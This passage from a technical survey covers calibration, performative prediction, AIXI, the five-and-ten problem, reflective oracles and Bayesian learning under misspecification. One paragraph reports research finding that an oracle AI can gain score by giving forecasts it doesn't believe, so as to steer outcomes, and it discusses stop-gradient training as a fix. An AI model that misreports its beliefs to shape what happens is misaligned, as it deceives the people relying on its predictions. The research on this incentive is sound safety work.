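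The rule must be discontinuous. If the chance of rain were a continuous function of the forecast, it would have a fixed point, and a forecaster who gave that number every day would be calibrated. Dawid replied in the same issue with a simpler rule, that it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, which repeats the radio station's impossible case every day.

Oakes's argument requires only that such a record be possible, even if no mechanism makes the weather respond to forecasts, and for any prior there is one. The result doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the theorem concerns what the forecaster expects, and her prior gives these records a total probability of zero. But it shows that her certainty of being well calibrated comes from her prior and doesn't guarantee that she will be.

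Dawid also reached a more positive result in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). He proposed a demanding criterion of calibration and showed that any two series of forecasts that meet it for the same record must come to agree in the long run. He suggested treating the values they agree on as the objective probabilities, given the information the forecasters used. A forecaster can't meet this criterion when the weather follows Dawid's own simple rule.

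*Weak calibration* is easier to achieve because its tests change only gradually with the forecast, so they treat nearby forecasts as almost the same. Suppose the forecaster says 49% and 51% on alternate days, and it rains after every 49% and never after 51%. She fails if we judge the two forecasts separately, but if we judge them together, it rained on half of the days when she said about 50%. In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008), each player in a repeated game chooses the best act given a public prediction from a weakly calibrated algorithm. The predictions are frequently close to a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing only their own act. The forecaster can therefore learn to make nearly self-fulfilling forecasts, instead of calculating them in advance as the radio station had to.

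### Must a Bayesian expect to succeed?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) makes a related complaint about learning the truth. Suppose a forecaster watches the weather forever and, after each day, gives a probability that rain will eventually stop for good. No finite record settles whether it will. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further run of weather would put her probability at one half or more and another would put it below one half.

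Suppose an open-minded forecaster is asked whether rain will eventually stop for good. We can give her dry days until her probability that it will reaches one half, then a mixture of rainy and dry days until that probability falls below one half, then more dry days, and so on. The rain keeps coming back, so the right answer is no, but she never settles on it. Yet by a theorem much like Dawid's, she must give probability 1 to settling on the right answer. We can construct such a sequence for any open-minded forecaster.

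The forecaster also fails on a great many records. Suppose two players take turns extending a record, each adding a finite run of days as long as they like. The second player can make sure that the forecaster never stops changing her mind, whatever the first player does. Mathematicians call a set of records *topologically typical* if the second player can always force the resulting record into it. Belot objects that the forecaster is certain of success on a problem where failure is typical, and that Bayesian theory doesn't allow her to admit she might fail. He doesn't blame her for failing, since non-Bayesian methods that stay open-minded fail in the same way.

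But this sense of "typical" is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* gives the example of a fair coin. The proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so are topologically atypical. The second player can prevent the proportion from settling by adding ever longer runs of heads and tails. Nobody would call it arrogant to expect a fair coin's proportion of heads to settle. Belot can answer that the coin's probabilities come from the coin, while the weather forecaster's certainty comes only from her own prior. This is the stronger part of his case, and Dawid had the same worry.

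Zaffora Blando also shows that whether the conflict arises depends on the question. For several classes of problems that are close to continuous, success is both certain under the forecaster's prior and topologically typical. But every sufficiently complex class includes problems where only one of these holds.

In *Bayesian Humility*, Adam Elga responds by dropping countable additivity, the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, which Ann's universal type space also needed. This lets a Bayesian doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. But Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) show in *Deceptive Credences* that the modest credences Elga and others propose can fail in a worse way by being deceptive, which means that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

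### Training on the results of one's own predictions

Machine-learning systems often affect the data that they later learn from. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using it. The *performative risk* of the model is its average loss on the data it produces:

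PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z, θ) when z comes from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on a single piece of data z. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces. When we check for stability, we hold the data fixed and vary only the model, and when we check for optimality, the data change too.

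The radio station example shows that the stable forecast can differ from the forecast with the lowest average error. Suppose each driver takes the coast road with probability 0.6 − 0.5x, where x is the station's forecast, and we score the forecast by its squared error for each driver. The stable forecast is 0.4, with an average error of 0.24. The average error for any forecast x is 0.6 − 1.7x + 2x², which is lowest at x = 0.425, where it is about 0.2388. At this forecast the true share is 0.3875, so the station slightly overstates the traffic. The average error still falls because the higher forecast makes the drivers' choices easier to predict, which more than offsets the overstatement.

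One way to find a stable model is to use the current model, collect the resulting data, train a new model on them and repeat. With squared error, each new forecast is the last observed share. Starting from 0.6, the station forecasts 0.3, then 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, each half as far from the stable forecast of 0.4 as the one before. If the share were 1 − x instead, the stable forecast would be 0.5, but starting from 0.6, the forecasts would alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

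*Performative Prediction* proves that this kind of retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most some number β. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some number γ. Finally, a change in the model must move the data by at most ε times as much, where ε is less than γ/β. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5 in the first version of the station's problem and exactly 1 in the second. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met.

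Neural networks usually break the second condition, because their loss is not convex in their settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions and not directly on its settings, and proves convergence without needing convexity in the settings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, train each new model on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and prove that this converges for a wider class of problems. The 1 − x problem illustrates why earlier data help. If the station forecast the average of its last two observed shares, then after forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 it would forecast 0.5, 0.55, 0.475 and 0.4875, and its forecasts would converge to one half. All of these methods require someone to notice that the model is affecting its data,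 and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect this in a stream of data.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which one can minimize performative risk directly. Suppose that a borrower's chance of default always equals the bank's forecast. Every forecast is then stable. A forecast of one half has an average squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error. But minimizing this error gives the bank no reason to prefer a forecast of 0, where no borrower defaults, to a forecast of 1, where every borrower does. If the bank wants to avoid defaults, it has to include them in the loss function.

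Treutlein and Hudson study the same incentive in an *oracle*, an AI system built only to answer questions. They find that an oracle can score better with a forecast it doesn't believe, as the station does with 0.425, even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers training the oracle with a stop-gradient, which makes the training procedure treat the outcome as given, so the oracle gets no credit for influencing it. Caie's critics want to score credences in the same way. For the coast road, this method leads to 0.4, but it can't help with Ann's lamp, which has no fixed point.

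## Can an artificial agent learn about a world that contains it?

The radio station could calculate a forecast that would come true because it knew how the drivers would respond. An agent that doesn't know this has to learn it from experience. If some of the drivers are also learning about the station, each side is trying to predict something that depends on its own predictions. A Bayesian agent can learn only what its prior allows, so it can learn about such a world only if its prior can include worlds that contain the agent and its predictions.

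### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which assumes very little about its world. At each step AIXI performs an action a, and the world returns an observation o and a number r, the reward. AIXI wants as much total reward as possible by some final step m. At step k it chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

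where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- Each program q is a possible world, and U is a universal computer that can run any of them. The condition on q keeps only the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards. The list begins with everything that has happened so far, so a program that conflicts with the record drops out. This is conditioning.
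- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple worlds. This is the *Solomonoff prior*, named after Ray Solomonoff.
- The square brackets hold the reward still to come.
- The sums average over what the world might return, and each "max" picks the best action at a later step, given what AIXI will have seen by then.
- "Arg max" means that the formula returns the best action itself and not its value.

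Suppose the walker decides about her umbrella at the last step, after a long dry spell, and only two programs fit the record. One is 10 bits long and prints dry weather forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints dry weather through yesterday and rain from today. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives dry weather a probability of 8/9. Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of about 8.9, and taking it has an expected value of 6.

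The prior makes AIXI a very good forecaster. If we score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, AIXI's total score never falls more than n bits behind that of any n-bit program. Demski and Garrabrant point out in their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that this holds even if no program describes the true world. But they add that every known result about how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, assumes that some program does. For example, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the world is drawn at random from its prior, which is nearly true by definition.

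A world with AIXI in it doesn't meet the assumption that the world is computable, because no computer can run AIXI. Suppose a computer could calculate AIXI's forecasts. Another program could then repeat the calculation every day and print whichever weather AIXI gave the lower probability, as in Dawid's rule for defeating a forecaster. That program would be one of the worlds in the prior, so AIXI would have to learn to predict it, which contradicts its being wrong every day.

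A computer can still approximate the weights. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to the total whenever the program turns out to fit the record. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise. A quantity that a computer can approach from below like this is *lower semicomputable*. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that AIXI's mixture of worlds has this property but its choices do not. AIXI chooses between actions by comparing their values, and a computer with only lower bounds on those values can't be sure which is higher.

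A weaker property is being *limit computable*, which means that a computer can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be able to confirm that it has settled. AIXI with an unlimited horizon isn't even limit computable. An agent that always comes within some small margin of AIXI's expected reward is limit computable, but its choices still aren't lower semicomputable. So if two AIXIs meet, each faces a world that its prior leaves out, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

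### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input. He never has to think about himself. AIXI and the walker with her decision table are both agents of this kind.

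Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world has no fixed boundary through which her inputs and outputs pass, and it may contain copies of her. She is smaller than the world, is made of the same material as everything else in it, and can examine and alter herself. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and since she will make only one, it isn't obvious what she is comparing when she asks which choice would be best.

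Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent can go wrong when it reasons about a world that contains it. Their agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent and its world are two short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one in the time allowed, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

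The search can unexpectedly succeed. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5. The second half is true too, because in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
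3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this by going through steps 1 and 2.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P has a proof, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the five.

Every step is valid and P is true, but P doesn't help the agent choose. "If I take the ten I get 0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the ten, whatever it would have got by taking it. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took the ten. In Savage's theory, the user supplies this information in her table. An agent that has to work out the consequences from a description of the world that includes itself has no such table.

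This agent does worse when it has longer to think, because it takes the ten only if it runs out of time. Experience doesn't help either, since the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the result. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about what both acts yield and then chooses the better act according to that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

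Conditional probabilities offer no escape if the agent is certain of its choice, since Jeffrey's theory can't rank an act of probability zero.

### Players who learn about each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs and sees every move the others make. She starts with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. Suppose each prior has a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Then, with probability 1, the players' forecasts converge to the truth, and their play eventually comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium.

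An agent can learn the rule another agent follows even if it starts by giving that rule a small probability. Suppose Bob follows a rule that determines each of his moves. Ann gives a probability of 1% to that rule and 99% to the idea that he tosses a coin. Each move that fits the rule doubles its odds, which start at 1 to 99, reach about 10 to 1 after ten rounds, and pass 10,000 to 1 after twenty.

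The theorem covers only what the players observe, so Ann may stay wrong forever about how Bob would react to something she never does. In a repeated game with known payoffs, this error doesn't matter much, because some Nash equilibrium produces the same play. It matters more when she also has to learn the rewards. She might believe that any change in her behavior would lead to disaster, and so never make a change that would test this belief.

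A grain of truth is hard to ensure when both players are learning. Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. Each starts out believing that the other shows either heads every time or tails every time. From the second round on, Ann's best response is to copy Bob's last coin. But copying isn't on Bob's list of possible strategies for Ann, so his prior has no grain of truth. If we add copying to his list and he becomes convinced that Ann copies, his best response is to switch sides every round, which isn't on Ann's list. Meulemans and colleagues explain that each addition to one list can change the best response that the other list has to include. The players need a fixed point, a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs over the strategies on it.

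John Nachbar showed in 1997 that considering a longer list of possible strategies may not help players learn to predict each other. Roughly, suppose that whenever the players can learn to predict a strategy, they can also learn to predict equally simple variations on it, whichever player uses them. Then in a large class of games, a player's best response to her beliefs is a strategy that her opponent cannot learn to predict.

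The reasoning resembles Oakes's construction of weather that defeats any forecaster. Suppose Ann's best response, s, belongs to the set. Bob can work out what s will show next and show the opposite. This strategy is as simple as s, so it belongs to the set too. By assumption, Ann can learn to predict it and then win every round. But s loses every round against it, so s can't have been her best response.

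Under Nachbar's theorem, players can still learn or optimize, but they can't always do both if what they can learn is varied in this way. The argument also depends on Bob being able to work out what Ann will show, which he can't do if s tells her to toss a fair coin.

### An oracle for questions about itself

Alan Turing studied computers equipped with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about computers that use it. The remaining questions require a second oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a *reflective oracle*, which handles questions about computers that use it.

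Given a program M, an input h and a fraction p, the oracle answers yes if the probability that M prints 1 on input h is greater than p, and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomize, answering yes with any fixed probability.

Letting the oracle randomize prevents contradictions. Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because M would then never print 1, and always answering no would be wrong because M would then always print 1. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, M prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the value at which the oracle is allowed to toss a coin. This is Ann's lamp from Caie's example, except that Ann's credence of one half turned the lamp off, whereas the oracle's coin leaves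 it on half the time.

The coin game works out the same way. Suppose Ann asks the oracle whether Bob's probability of showing heads is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same question about her and shows tails if the answer is yes. If Bob's probability were above one half, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, a contradiction. If it were below one half, she would always show tails and he would always show heads, again a contradiction. So both probabilities must be exactly one half. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players reach it without anyone telling them to randomize.

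To see why a consistent oracle exists, imagine a table that gives a probability of "yes" for every possible question. From this table we can calculate how every program behaves when it uses the table as its oracle. That behavior determines which answers are allowed. If the program's probability of producing the output in question is above p, the answer must be yes. If it is below p, the answer must be no, and if it equals p, the answer may be yes with any probability. The oracle is consistent if the behavior it produces allows every entry in the table.

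Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, because the required answer jumps from no to yes at p, as it did for the drivers who all had the same threshold. But because randomizing is allowed at the jump, every value between no and yes is allowed there too. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani extends Brouwer's to functions that return a range of allowed values, and it guarantees a fixed point here. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a version of it for infinitely many questions.

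There may be more than one fixed point. If a program checks whether its probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answer can consistently be always yes, always no, or decided by a fair coin flip.

Programs that can run forever need a further rule. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never prints anything. The oracle divides the missing 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs, so it treats the program's probability of printing 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5.

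A program can use the oracle to find such a probability to any precision. It first tests whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth. The oracle answers randomly only when the probability is exactly at the boundary between the two halves, so either answer leaves a range that contains it.

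In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of strategies. The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, so it includes all computable strategies. It also includes the best responses to any lower semicomputable prior over the class, because a program can calculate them by consulting the oracle. An AIXI-like agent with access to the oracle can therefore assign positive probability to a world that contains other agents like it.

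Nachbar's argument doesn't refute this. Bob can still write a program that queries the oracle about Ann's next coin and tries to show the opposite side, but when she is indifferent, the oracle may give him only the probabilities of a coin toss.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also found that a grain of truth isn't enough in an unknown world, because a Bayesian agent may never try the actions that would correct its mistakes. They got a better result with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable world with several such agents, the agents come to play approximate Nash equilibria even if they don't initially know how the world works.

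However, no computer can run the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a computer can approach their answers but can never determine how close it is. According to MIRI's essay, the agents, unlike Emmy, also need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor published a fuller version of the solution in 2025. They obtain convergence in Kalai and Lehrer's sense when the players know the rules of the repeated game. They also apply the method to agents that predict their own behavior instead of planning it all in advance. An earlier agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, has one mixture of hypotheses about its world and a separate one about its own policy. It evaluates each action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, then picks the best. Its inventors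 proved in 2023 that it comes to act like AIXI if its true policy is among its hypotheses and some further conditions hold. They hadn't shown that any class of policies meets the first requirement, but the reflective oracle supplies such a class.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each of their hypotheses, called a *universe*, assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The agent starts with a prior over universes and conditions on its actions as well as its observations, so its own actions count as evidence about which universe it is in.

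The prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself illustrates this. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent strongly suspects, but isn't certain, that the other player is built like itself.

| Universe | Prior | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 1 |
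| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 0.1 | 3 |

If the agent conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, and the expected reward is 1.6. If it conditions on defecting, that probability falls to 0.2 and the expected reward is 1.4, so the agent cooperates. With these rewards, it will cooperate whenever it thinks the two players are more than 75% likely to act the same way. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50%, whatever it did itself. It would expect a reward of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

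An agent that treats its own actions as evidence about the world follows evidential decision theory, which contradicts Ortega's rule that a subject can never learn from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues considered the causal alternative, in which the agent updates on observations but not on its own acts. They chose the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current machine-learning models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. They also argue that an agent has no reason to treat its act as an intervention, because it is part of the world and doesn't act on it from outside. This won't persuade a defender of causal decision theory, who can agree that a choice is an event inside the world and still ask what it causes.

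Two older ideas about acts reappear in the mathematics. The agent's mixture must give every action a positive probability after every history, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. This is close to Levi's weak thesis. The agent also has a probability for each of its own acts but, as in Jeffrey's theory, never uses these probabilities to choose if it plans perfectly. They matter only for agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead and rely on their self-model to predict what they will do after that.

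The first main theorem shows that if the mixture gives positive probability to the true universe, the agent's forecasts of both its observations and its own actions converge to the truth with probability 1. The proof applies the same result about merging opinions that Kalai and Lehrer used. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the true universe includes the agent, whose behavior depends on its prior. Changing the prior to give the true universe positive probability may therefore change which universe is true. For AIXI, the true environment stays the same whatever prior the designer picks.

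Linking beliefs about oneself and others can also improve predictions. In the table, the universe where both players cooperate has a probability of 0.4. If the agent treated the players as independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When that universe is the true one, the surprise is 1.32 bits under the linked prior and 2 bits under the independent one. Meulemans and colleagues call the difference, 0.68 bits, the universe's degree of *functional similarity*. The linked prior predicts worse when the players turn out to differ, but its average surprise, weighted by its own probabilities, can't be higher than the independent prior's.

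A Solomonoff prior provably always links an agent and its environment. If each needs a 1,000-bit program but the two programs share nearly all their content, describing both together takes little more than 1,000 bits instead of 2,000, so the prior gives the pair far more weight than it would if the two were independent. For any level of similarity, some agent and environment exceed it.

The second main theorem shows that when such agents meet in repeated games with the grains of truth and uncertainty, they come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others resemble it, and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. In more general worlds, the agents approach a version of this equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated.

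This allows copies to cooperate, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make exactly that policy the best response. An agent that always cooperates never observes what its copy would have done if the agent had defected, so it never tests its belief about that. Another agent might be convinced that departing from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then keep to the routine and never learn otherwise. AIXI can have dogmatic beliefs too, but this kind of agent can have an additional type because it treats its own acts as evidence about the universe it lives in.

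### The reflective universal inductor

All of this assumes a prior over universes that includes the agent's own. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over sequences of actions and observations doesn't meet this requirement. The behavior of one such agent, which Wyeth and Hutter examined in 2025, isn't lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses don't include its own universe. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One adapts the reflective oracle to universes. The other, the new *reflective universal inductor*, is a mixture over all universes whose programs may consult an oracle about that same mixture.

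The new oracle reports whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is b, given the history h, is greater than p. As before, it may randomize only when that probability equals p. The mixture averages over programs that consult the oracle, and the oracle's answers depend on the mixture, so the construction again needs a fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each program positive weight, but they don't know whether it is unique.

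| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What the questions are about | any program that uses the oracle | the mixture that the agent predicts with |
| Programs that never print anything | the oracle divides their probability arbitrarily | they add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | agents may have different ones | all agents share one |
| Questions per output | no limit | a limit that the program must compute beforehand |
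| Planning | unlimited horizon | finite horizon, approximate |

With the reflective oracle, a universe containing one or more of these agents belongs to the class that the agents consider, provided that a program with the oracle can run the rest of the world. The agents therefore have their grain of truth, and the convergence theorems apply. With the inductor, the limit on questions rules out exact planning, so Meulemans and colleagues use agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time. Universes containing these agents also belong to the class that the agents consider. If the planning horizon grows without limit and the planning error shrinks to zero, the agents approach an equilibrium of the same general kind.

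The growing horizon is essential. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest is not guaranteed to end up planning without limit by absorbing each improvement into its self-model. Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior for which this fails, even though the agent has its grain of truth. The failure extends to Self-AIXI, whose inventors had conjectured that a condition ruling it out would hold for all reasonable classes of hypotheses.

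Neither kind of agent is computable. A practical system such as a neural network would probably lack the grain of truth and could only approximate Bayes' rule, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory would still hold. They also point out that all the agents must use the same oracle, which is why they can predict each other consistently. The oracle's answers come from a fixed point that has, in effect, been worked out before the agents meet. Two learners built independently would not have this shared source. The oracle therefore solves the grain-of-truth problem partly by placing the agreement outside the agents, much as Aumann's model placed the partitions outside Ann and Bob.

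### Starting from physics

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops the requirement that the true world be among the hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe can't have a full description of something larger than itself, so each hypothesis may leave some things unspecified. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an act by its worst expected result across the set.

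If the walker's hypothesis gives only a range for the probability of rain, from 0.2 to 0.5, leaving the umbrella is worth 5 in the worst case and taking it is worth 6, so she takes it. If the hypothesis gave a single probability of 0.3, she would leave the umbrella.

The theory also removes the agent from the centre of its hypotheses. AIXI's programs have to predict the readings of AIXI's own sensors, so a program must specify where the sensors are in the universe and how physical events translate into readings, as well as the laws of physics. This requirement makes a true description of the world longer and favours odd hypotheses about the agent. For example, "The laws of physics change when my camera goes dark" is only slightly longer than the ordinary laws, because a dark camera is easy to describe in terms of readings. An agent like AIXI could therefore become quite uncertain about physics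 when someone covers its camera.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical state of the universe and the outputs of all programs together. From this, a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* determines which programs the universe is running. The agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's own program, and on what inputs. Ordinary probabilities don't work here, because asking whether the universe is running a program has content only while the agent leaves the program's output open, without assigning it a probability. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, for example, the universe trivially counts as computing 2 + 2. The agent must leave its own future behavior open in the same way to consider what would happen if it acted differently.

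The most serious objection concerns the theory's *monotonicity principle*, which requires that running more programs never make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rank having both at least as high as having either alone, and having either at least as high as having neither. So neither room can be so horrible that it would be better never to see it. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and for any agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of the universe. Most people can think of lives they would consider worse than death, so the theory doesn't fit human preferences, and the known ways of reconciling the two have strange consequences.

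The theory needs no oracle, because a hypothesis can leave unspecified whatever the agent cannot describe. But Kosoy and Appel introduced it for finite sets and simple extensions of them, and did not prove that an agent using it learns faster or more reliably than one like AIXI.

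## Can a Bayesian allow for possibilities missing from the model?

Kosoy and Appel's agent can leave part of its world unspecified, but it has to know that the part exists. The walker hasn't thought of gales at all, so she didn't choose to leave them out of her table, and her probabilities for rain and dry weather already add up to 1.

### Small worlds

Savage compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, since a person lists all the states and then settles on one policy. At the extreme, this would mean choosing a policy today for the rest of one's life, in every detail. Savage called that extreme "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it. He thought even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power. He therefore intended the theory for a *small world*, a simplified version of the *grand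 world*, which contains everything relevant.

Each small-world state is one set in a partition of the grand-world states, and each small-world consequence is a grand-world act. In Savage's example, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible treats owning either car as a definite result, although how much he enjoys it depends on many things he can't foresee.

This can distort the inferred probabilities. Suppose the walker can bet on the weather and the prize is a picnic basket, worth 10 to her on a dry day but only 2 in the rain. If her probability of rain is 0.3, a bet on rain is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to her and a bet on dry weather is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Anyone who treats the basket as a fixed consequence will infer that her probability of rain is 0.6 / 7.6, or about 0.08. If all the prizes lose the same share of their value in the rain, her choices will still look consistent, so the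 mistake won't be visible from them. Savage knew of this problem and thought it unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he had no usable test for it.

Enlarging a small world can also reverse a decision. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, considers whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car for a work trip. He rates the economy car at 2 and gives a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he rates the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, an average of 3.4. When he also considers how his chairman will react, the ratings drop to 8 and −4 and the average to 0.8, so he should rent the economy car. In Savage's ideal, the original ratings would already have reflected the chairman's reaction. Loui accepts that they often won't, and treats each analysis as an argument that a fuller one can defeat.

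Binmore concludes that Bayesian decision theory belongs only in small worlds. He compares people who apply it everywhere to geometers who find that the angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees and assume the same of a triangle covering half the earth. The theory requires a person's opinions to be consistent, which she can ensure only if she can examine in advance everything she might learn. This is possible in a game, almost by definition, but not in scientific research. Binmore also doubts that consistency should always come first. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each is accurate in its own domain.

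He still considers the theory as good a modelling tool as any available, and he does not object to statisticians whose priors have worked well on similar problems. He rejects the claim that the theory is the only rational way to decide. A Bayesian might reply that an imperfect model is better than none, but whether that is true depends on how badly the model can fail.

### When the truth is not on the list

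Conditioning can't raise a probability of zero, because the posterior probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) / P(E), and the numerator is zero whenever P(H) is. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, requires every state to have a positive probability, which avoids the problem only for states included in the model.

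In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to the posterior when none of the hypotheses is true. Under fairly general conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P(x) is the true probability of each observation x and Q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the two agree, and it is large if the hypothesis gives a very low probability to something that happens fairly often.

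Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but Ann considers only the hypotheses that it does so 60% or 99% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 99% by 0.99 / 0.6 = 1.65. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.4 / 0.01 = 40. In a typical run of four heads and a tail, the odds therefore shift towards 60% by a factor of 40 / 1.65⁴, or about 5.4. If she starts with even odds and sees 80 heads in 100 tosses, she ends up more than 400 trillion to one in favour of 60%, although 99% is slightly closer to 80% than 60% is.

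The closest hypothesis may also lead to worse decisions than one that fits the data less well. If a bet on heads costs 0.70 and pays 1, it earns an average of 0.10 per toss. Ann is now almost certain that it loses 0.10 on average, so she refuses it every time. If she had settled on 99%, which fits the data far worse, she would have accepted it.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the theorem guarantees only that the posterior will concentrate on the pair. This is why Demski's observer of a fair coin, who considered only biases of one-third and two-thirds, kept switching between them. The grain-of-truth condition excludes both cases by assumption.

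### Probabilities that conditioning cannot reach

Even if a person lists every state and gives each a positive probability, her prior may prevent her from reaching the true probabilities by learning part of the truth. Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei named this limit the *Bayes Blind Spot* in 2017.

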